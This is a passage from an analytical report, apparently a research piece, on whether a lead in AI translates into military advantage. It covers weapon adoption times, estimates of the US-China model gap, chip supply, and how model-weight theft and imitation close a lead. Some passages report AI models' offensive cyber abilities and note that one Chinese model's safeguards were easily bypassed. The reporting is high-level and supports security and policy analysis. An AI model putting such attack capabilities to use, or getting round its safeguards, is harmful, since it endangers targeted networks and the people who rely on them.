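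| Fire Scout unmanned helicopter | Contract to clearance for operations | 7 years | Steckler |
| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | American agreement to first arrival | 15 months | Steckler |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract to combat | Under a year | Steckler |
| Ukrainian drones | Testing and approval only | As little as two weeks | Steckler |

Testing took up most of the seven years before the Navy cleared the Fire Scout helicopter. It first flew a year after the Navy signed the contract, then went through six more years of development and assessment. Five years after clearing it, the Navy decided to get rid of it.

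LUCAS was quick to develop partly because its maker reverse-engineered an Iranian drone, the Shahed, and so had much less to design. A follower can also save time by copying a weapon the leader has already proved. Ukraine cut its testing from one or two years to weeks because its drones are cheap enough to abandon. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler, which nobody could do with a missile-defence system.

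People also take time to learn new equipment. Operators of the US Army's more advanced drones train for at least a year. The Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based software update that was ready because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

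Better AI could shorten some of these steps. Suppose a 36-month conversion consists of 12 months of design, nine of testing, nine of production, and six of training and integration. If AI makes design ten times as fast and testing twice as fast, the total falls to about 21 months. The follower gets the same AI six months later and saves the same amount of time, so the lead in forces is still six months. But that lead is harder to cancel, because the follower would now have to convert in 29% less time than the leader, rather than 17% less.

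### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some states absorb a military innovation and others do not. In Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he applies it to AI. An innovation makes two demands on a state:

- **Money.** This depends on how much each unit costs and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology spreads faster because companies have their own reasons to copy it.
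- **Organisational change.** This depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task, and whether it threatens the status of powerful groups such as fighter pilots.

According to a review of Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state that wants to adopt a military innovation will succeed if its financial and organisational resources exceed what adoption requires. Otherwise it can try, but may fail. Rich states can usually buy an innovation that is merely expensive, so the balance of power is more likely to shift when an innovation requires major reorganisation.

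Navies faced both demands when they adopted the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it but was committed to battleships, so it used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, after two decades of work, China was only beginning to become competent at it. In the Battle of France in 1940, both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better way of using them together.

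The theory is discouraging for a leader in AI that also has the world's strongest military. Horowitz thinks such militaries often struggle to imagine using a technology in ways that would disrupt them. They adopt it readily when it helps people do their existing jobs. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, threatened nobody's career. The US military didn't fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself and might have threatened some careers.

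Steckler saw a similar failure in the Army. From 2014, the Army paired its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, which took longer to launch than an Apache and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. Army commanders had treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots and never worked out how to fight differently with it.

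Adoption-capacity theory explains these cases better than it predicts new ones. Horowitz acknowledges that explanations based on a military's culture risk being circular, because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. The theory also doesn't give the number of months that the formula needs. Horowitz worries in an undated ChinaTalk interview, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will be slow to use them, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster".

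### Is China faster?

The American record in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic was the first company to put its most advanced models on classified US government networks, but it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step it had never taken against an American company, and Anthropic sued. According to a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force warned many of its biggest contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month it told them to disregard the instruction for now. Contractors that had started replacing the software may have wasted their effort, and those still using it can't be sure the Pentagon will let them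 keep it.

Despite the dispute, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Times story. A Pentagon official also said that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is well within the Pentagon's target of 30 days, which Captain Kyle Dotterrer describes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute.

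By contrast, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. These figures probably measure different things, since giving staff access to a chatbot is much simpler than approving a model for a weapon or a command system.

The Pentagon has also been reorganising. In 2025 it moved its main AI office from the senior leadership into the research and development branch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), this could put its AI plans at risk. Another change gave each group of related weapons a single executive in charge of buying them. Steckler notes that this simplifies decisions in theory but gives one office specialised work that several teams used to share. According to Dotterrer, officers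 who go through the Army's AI training programme have worse promotion prospects than the rest of the force, because the four years it takes leave them too little time for the assignments that lead to promotion.

The best public evidence on China comes from procurement documents. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. The PLA wants AI for drone swarms, cyber defence, tracking ships, targeting satellites and advising commanders. Many requests set short development times, which suggests a strategy of trying many things cheaply and learning from the failures.

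These documents show what the PLA wants to buy, which may be very different from what its units can use. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of drones within two years but, according to Steckler, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline, so a list of American requests from 2023 would have been a poor guide to what US forces had two years later. The PLA also has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI. Its leaders don't trust the chain of command and may rely on AI to make up for weak officers, which could speed up adoption but make the results worse.

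Fighter programmes allow a rough comparison of how quickly China and the United States field new weapons. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew in January 2011, and the defence ministry announced that it was in service in September 2017, less than seven years later. The American F-35 first flew in December 2006, and the Marine Corps declared its version ready for combat in July 2015, after eight and a half years. The two announcements may not have meant the same level of readiness, and the F-35 had to meet the needs of three services. Still, a difference of nearly two years would more than cancel a six-month lead in AI.

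So China may well be faster at building weapons, but there is little evidence that it is faster at learning to use them, and its long struggle with carriers suggests that it isn't. War would change both countries' conversion times. Steckler expects a total war with a peer to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles in the United States, though not all the technical and industrial ones. A government convinced that it had only months to exploit a lead might act with similar urgency in peacetime.

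### Software on existing hardware

Militaries can put better AI to use fastest in cyber operations and planning software, which need little new equipment. If each side needs one month to deploy a new model and the leader is six months ahead, a follower that cut its deployment time to zero would still be five months behind.

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first to get such a capability has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialised models found some of the same serious software vulnerabilities as Mythos, so a rival may not need an equally good model. Officials told the Times that American agencies were testing whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks, so even the cyber route takes some time after a model is ready. Horowitz also warns in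 his ChinaTalk interview that a state cannot simply switch on an attack against a well-defended network.

Maven is the clearest example of better AI quickly improving military planning. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. But Steckler notes that Maven had been in development since 2017. The slow part was building a system that commanders would use. Once it existed, a better model could improve it quickly. A state can therefore do much of this work before it has the model that gives it a lead.

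The US military used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran and struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, a small fraction of the 5,000 that Maven could process, so processing targets even faster would probably have added little. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success, even against an opponent much weaker than China.

Software is also harder to use near the front, where an enemy can cut the connection to a data centre. A drone has to carry its own computer and power supply, and the best object-recognition models that fit on such small computers perform about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. A leader may therefore be able to use its best models at headquarters long before it can use a version of them at the front.

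Some weapons need only a small addition to benefit from better AI. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for about $300 per drone. According to a study that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% gives an army five times as many hits, the same gain as from a fivefold increase in drone production. AI also shortens training. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that operators could learn to use such systems in about 30 minutes. However, Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform fully autonomous systems.

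### Drones, missiles and factories

A country that leads in AI can still fall behind in producing weapons if it builds factories more slowly. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead in AI and each country starts building when it gets the necessary model. Counting from when the United States gets the model, the American factory would open in month 24 at the earliest. China would start in month 6 and open its factory between months 12 and 15, at least nine months before the American one.

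The United States could avoid this by converting car factories, which takes six to ten months. It would then be ready by month 10 and keep some of its lead. Either country could also build factories before it had the AI, if it was willing to pay for capacity it might never use.

Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly production grows after a sudden rise in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
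|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.6 times | 4.5 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | No growth | 1.7 times |

They infer from cases like these that drone output, which now doubles about every 33 months, could double every 10 to 16 months. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, and they think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. Humanoid robots are more tightly limited because their joints need precise gears called reducers, and the present supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

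Getting parts is a particular problem for the United States. Steckler reports that Chinese companies make 90% of the drones in the American commercial market and that American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare-earth minerals. He quotes one drone manufacturer who says that building drones in the United States, where weapons can't contain Chinese components, is "literally 100 times more expensive". If the leader in AI depends on its follower for parts, its conversion time might grow just when it wants to use its lead.

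New kinds of weapons take longest because they require experiments before production can begin. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to mass-produce missile interceptors, but an existing one, THAAD, was slow to develop. Lockheed began testing it in 1995 and had years of failures, which the company blamed partly on rushed development. The Army fielded the first system in 2008. Better AI might have caught many of the faults before launch, but finding the rest would still have required firing interceptors at targets. Horowitz thinks powerful AI could bring advances in stealth materials, laser weapons or finding submarines, but that it is hard to predict which will come when. That makes it risky for a leader to count on any one of them arriving before its lead runs out.

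### An industrial explosion

These estimates assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière set aside the possibility of robots building more robots, which researchers at Forethought call an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and automated factories reproduce themselves without human labour. Finally, machines build things atom by atom.

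Forethought has estimated how fast production could grow in three phases. In the first, better direction of human workers might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. In the third, tiny machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The first two estimates are at least comparable with wartime experience, but the third relies on analogies with living cells and on extrapolating past improvements in production.

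A yearly doubling is more remarkable than the table above may make it seem. A country at war can double its output of tanks by taking workers, steel and machine tools from the rest of the economy. In an industrial explosion, the whole system has to double, including the mines, power stations and parts suppliers. Davidson and MacAskill treat natural resources as one limit on how far this growth could go. A shortage of one part, such as reducers, could hold it up much earlier.

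The slower the doubling, the more it matters who starts with the larger industrial base. If the follower starts with *k* times as many robots and factories, and both sides double at the same rate, the leader needs a head start of

doubling time × log₂ *k*

to draw level. Against a follower with four times the industrial base, that is two years if the doubling time is one year, but only two weeks if it is one week. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Cipher Brief. In the early phases, an American lead of a few months in AI would probably not make up for that difference. In the last phase, a few weeks might be enough, provided the leader reached it first.

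Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. Such a state might find it easier to order construction and override local opposition. To do so, it would have to get AI good enough to run its factories before the leader's industry had outgrown its own. A follower six months behind in AI could easily do that if industry doubled once a year, because the leader's industry would grow by only about 40% in that time.

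## How far apart are the leading AI powers now?

In most of the examples so far, the follower is six months behind the leader. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, similarly put the American lead over China at "somewhere in the order of six months or so" at a Harvard forum in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Other estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year, partly because analysts measure different things.

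### How analysts measure the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap by scoring all models on one scale and finding how long ago the leader's best model first reached the follower's present score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one such scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

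For example, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and it scored 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Moonshot was nearly seven months behind. The best American model was about five points ahead at the time. Twelve days later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. The gap in scores grew to nine points, although the lag in time had grown by only 12 days.

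The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method, adapted from school testing, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the leader solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points lower solves about 9% of them.

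Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The Progress Index keeps to a common scale over time, whereas the firm's Intelligence Index is useful for ranking new models but changes its tests from version to version. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026.

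Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so his figures are a fair guide to China's position, but they overstate its lag if Chinese companies keep better models to themselves. Epoch AI also compares open and closed models, using its own index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives another estimate, based on METR's data on how long a task each model can complete.

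| Date | Follower | Scale | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Progress Index | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, average | Epoch index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's scale | About 8 months | CAISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, average | Epoch index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
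| September 2026 | Open-weight models | METR task length | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| November 4, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days | Raschka |
| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

On the Progress Index, the lag at release halved between January 2025 and November 2026. On Epoch's index, the average lag grew slightly up to May 2026, before either of the new Kimi models came out. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently. These figures suggest a modest narrowing.

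The last two rows show how much the measured lag can depend on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month because no better open-weight model came out, and the next strong release could reverse that at once. An average over several releases is therefore more informative than the lag on any one date.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, which would explain the difference. Two of DeepSeek V4's widest gaps were on CAISI's private tests. A commenter in the discussion thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* also preferred the tuning explanation,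 but mentioned a less charitable one, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

Lags also differ by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. That is longer than most of the general lags in the table, and a lead in AI could matter soonest in cyber operations.

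Some estimates are percentages, which are hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. The gap surely didn't triple in a month and then shrink again, so these percentages must come from different scales. A percentage also depends on where a scale starts. On Epoch's scale, Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 145 is 6% below Gemini 3 Pro's 154, but if Epoch added 1,000 to every score, the same gap would be less than 1%.

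Most analysts compare release dates, because companies rarely disclose when they finished training a model. Suppose an American company finishes training a model in January and releases it in April after testing, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July. The Chinese company is three months behind by release date and five months behind by training date.

The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that attackers could easily bypass its safeguards. Comparisons of public models leave out models like Mythos Preview,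 which governments can get before the public does. The military lead may therefore be longer than the lead in public models, unless China's unreleased models are equally far ahead of its public ones.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A follower that progresses more slowly than the leader did would need longer than that to reach the leader's current level, as with China's two-month lag in AI 2027.

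### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

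American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, so the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model startled many people. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. The article's headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

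Rankings encourage such short estimates because they don't show how far apart the models are. On the Progress Index, a closed model had reached K3's score 95 days before K3's weights came out, but K3 looked only weeks behind because the two models ranked above it were both recent. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought K3 was probably worse in practice than on tests, and noted that Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort, usually with far more output per task than the American models used.

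K3 did worst at cyberattack, where military relevance is clearest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

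Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October. By December 3 it led the open-weight models on the Progress Index with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Observers disagreed about the trend. Ylli Bajraktari, who spoke alongside Sullivan at Harvard in October, described the race as increasingly "neck and neck". In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions.

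### What six months is worth

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR estimates that AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. At that rate, the leader's time horizon would be 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times that of a follower six months behind. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so a follower six months behind them would reach about 8.5 hours.

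| Lag | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Gap if horizons double every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 18 hours | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours | 2.1 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 6 hours | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours | 4.5 times |
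| 24 months | 100 times | 16 minutes | 21 times |

The last column uses the slower doubling time that Mozilla fitted to closed models in September. If progress has sped up from that pace to METR's, the lag in days can shrink without the gap shrinking. DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag would be a gap of a factor of 1.7 at the slower pace, while K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag is a factor of 1.8 at the faster one. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, saying that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

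For military purposes, a 3.2-fold gap matters most for tasks that fall between the two horizons of 8.5 and 27 hours. Both sides' models can usually do a task that would take an expert an hour, and neither side's can usually do one that would take a month, at least in one go. The simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. One of the two best American models completed it in six of ten attempts and the other in seven, while K3 completed it in one of ten.

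Even that difference may be smaller than it looks, because an attacker can often try again. If K3 has a 10% chance of success each time, seven independent attempts give it a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real target might shut out an intruder after the first failure. Retrying also wouldn't help much with the Chrome flaws if K3's true success rate on them is close to zero.

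A time horizon is also a poor guide to most other military tasks. It doesn't measure how well a model finds submarines or guides a drone that has lost its connection, or how much the model would speed up research that depends on flight tests. Success half the time may be fine for writing software that someone will check, but a disarming strike on nuclear forces would need to succeed almost every time. The time horizon also leaves out how many copies of the model each side can run.

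### Chips, electricity and deployment

The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), an essay on competition with China, cited an analysis of company plans that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make chips, so the full American advantage in production is larger. Sullivan also gave a figure of about 4%, but said that smuggling and remote access raised China's effective share to nearly 40%. If he meant 40% of Nvidia's output, China's disadvantage is 25 to 1 in chip production but only 2.5 to 1 in the computing power it can use.

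These figures cover current output and access, not each side's total stock of chips, and they might change in a crisis. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The United States could try to cut off that access, but it couldn't take back chips already smuggled into China.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic lists abundant, cheap energy among Chinese companies' strengths. Cheap power helps make up for less efficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. This advantage would matter more if China's chip supply grew, because new data centres could then get power sooner.

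China also leads in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, or about three months behind K3.1 Pro. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report of November 20 that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. A Center for a New American Security report, as translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts the price of Chinese models at as little as a seventeenth of that of comparable American ones.

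Commercially popular models are not necessarily in wide military use. The same report estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind and says its models are good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning. But it finds that the Chinese military hasn't deployed them widely, because they use too much power and respond too slowly. A lead of a few months in the best models is therefore weak evidence of which side's forces use more AI.

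### Could the United States get two years ahead?

Anthropic argues in its May essay that the United States could turn its lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power is the most important input to AI, and the United States and its allies have far more of it.
2. Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.
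3. The US government can close off much of this with tighter export controls, better enforcement and penalties for distillation.
4. AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so an advantage in chips would then compound.

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the US government does all this, and China doesn't get the abilities that American companies release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the government doesn't act. Chinese companies stay a few months behind but put AI to use faster, which shifts the balance of power towards China.

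Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to its models and, according to Anthropic, build them partly by copying American ones. That interest is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

If China starts six months behind and is 12 months behind two years later, it has progressed at 75% of the American pace. If it is 24 months behind by then, it has progressed at 25% of that pace. Forethought's equations give a rough idea of how much chips alone could affect the lag. They treat research speed as proportional to computing power raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.6. The table assumes that China learns nothing from American companies. Its second row uses an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's computing power.

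| China's computing power, relative to the United States | China's pace, relative to the United States | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% to 76% | 12 to 16 months |
| 9% | 24% to 49% | 18 to 24 months |

So Anthropic's range is plausible if the United States can stop nearly all copying, and less plausible if it can't. Evidence since May doesn't show the lead growing. On the Progress Index, K3 and K3.1 Pro were both closer to the frontier at release than DeepSeek-R1 had been. This doesn't refute Anthropic's forecast, which depends on new policies, but it does show that the United States is still far from the first scenario.

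Critics of export controls object that they push China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that China's large state chip programmes began years before the controls and still haven't caught up. Critics also argue that Chinese companies learn to be efficient when chips are scarce. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think it is too early to tell whether heavy American spending on computing or the leaner Chinese approach will give better results. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects the long-run gap between open and closed models to depend more on economics than on ability.

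Others question the goal. Sullivan thinks the most important race may be to avoid "a race to the bottom" on safety, though Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead would ease that pressure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, spying, distillation and the use of American models in research. A rival that depends mostly on American models would slow down too, but one that depends on its own resources would keep catching up.

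The first row of the table is evidence about which kind of rival China is. If China had 40% of America's computing power and no outside help, it should have fallen three to five months further behind each year, but it has roughly kept pace since January 2025. Chinese researchers may be unusually efficient, or chips may matter less than Forethought's equations imply. The figures also fit Anthropic's claim that much of China's progress comes from American models.

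## How quickly do theft and imitation close a lead?

A follower can learn from the leader by stealing its models or research methods, training on its models' outputs, reading its publications, hiring its staff, or noticing what it has achieved. A stolen model can close the gap almost immediately, but it soon goes out of date. Stolen research methods take longer to help the follower but may remain useful for years.

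### What the follower gets

| What reaches the follower | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, once | Chips to run it |
| Research methods | The ability to make later models | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
| A model's outputs (distillation) | Part of the model's ability | A good model of its own to train |
| Publications and former staff | Ideas, and experience of making them work | Time to reproduce the work |
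| Knowledge that something is possible | A reason to look in the right place | Almost everything else |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen methods. A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model without further research. A stolen method doesn't include a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to improve each of its language models in turn.

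Methods stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a stolen method that halves the computing power needed for training is worth about eight months of ordinary progress.

Methods are also hard to keep secret. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. A large training system is much harder to pass on because it may have tens of thousands of lines of code. Someone who has worked on such a system can also tell a new employer which approaches failed, information that companies rarely publish.

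Merely knowing that something works can save a follower a lot of time. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. It hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but the release still showed that reasoning at length worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

### A stolen model and a fifth of the chips

Suppose a follower is six months behind, has a fifth of the leader's chips, and steals the leader's best model. That chip ratio is realistic. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 cited in a Just Security article.

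On the day of the theft, the capability gap falls to nearly zero because both sides have the same model. A small gap remains because the leader has probably started on a successor. The leader can also run five copies of the model for every one the follower runs.

The gap then reopens as the leader improves its models. Under Forethought's equations, a follower with a fifth of the chips would progress at 38% to 62% of the leader's pace, so we assume half. The table shows the gap as the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level.

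| What the follower steals | Day of the theft | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Weights only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Weights and methods | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If the follower steals only the weights, it uses the stolen model until its own research catches up with that model. That takes a year, because it has to make up six months of the leader's progress at half the leader's speed. By then it is where it would have been without the theft. If it also steals the methods, it can build on the stolen model immediately, and after a year it is half as far behind the leader as it would be with the weights alone. It would need another 12 months at its own pace to reach the position the leader holds at that point.

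How quickly the gap in capability reopens after a theft depends first on how fast the leader improves. According to a guess in an Epoch AI newsletter, better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, six months after a theft of weights alone, the leader's software would be about three times as efficient as the follower's, with a range of 1.4 to 7 times. In Forethought's extreme case, where ten years of progress happen in one, a tenfold gap in efficiency would reopen in about five weeks.

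The effect of a theft also depends on how much the stolen model helps the follower's own research. The table assumes it doesn't help at all, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a model that can do the work of AI researchers. A follower with such a model would speed up too, as China does after the theft in *AI 2027*. If it had a fifth as many copies running as the leader and a fifth of the chips for experiments, it would probably still fall further behind, but more slowly. The first model able to automate AI research is therefore worth far more to a thief than the one before it.

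A follower that can keep stealing models doesn't need to keep up through its own research. Stealing the newest weights every six months would keep it at most six months behind, and three on average, however few chips it had for research. It would still need enough chips to run the models, but running a model is less demanding than training one. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's, but it runs the finished model on Huawei's.

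### How well do companies protect their weights?

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which became the standard reference on the subject. They identified 38 ways attackers might obtain a model's weights and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
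| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The levels that matter in a contest between the United States and China are 4 and 5. *Security*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that companies don't publish their level. But some have said which attackers they expect to stop. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its protections should defeat most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That puts its protections somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

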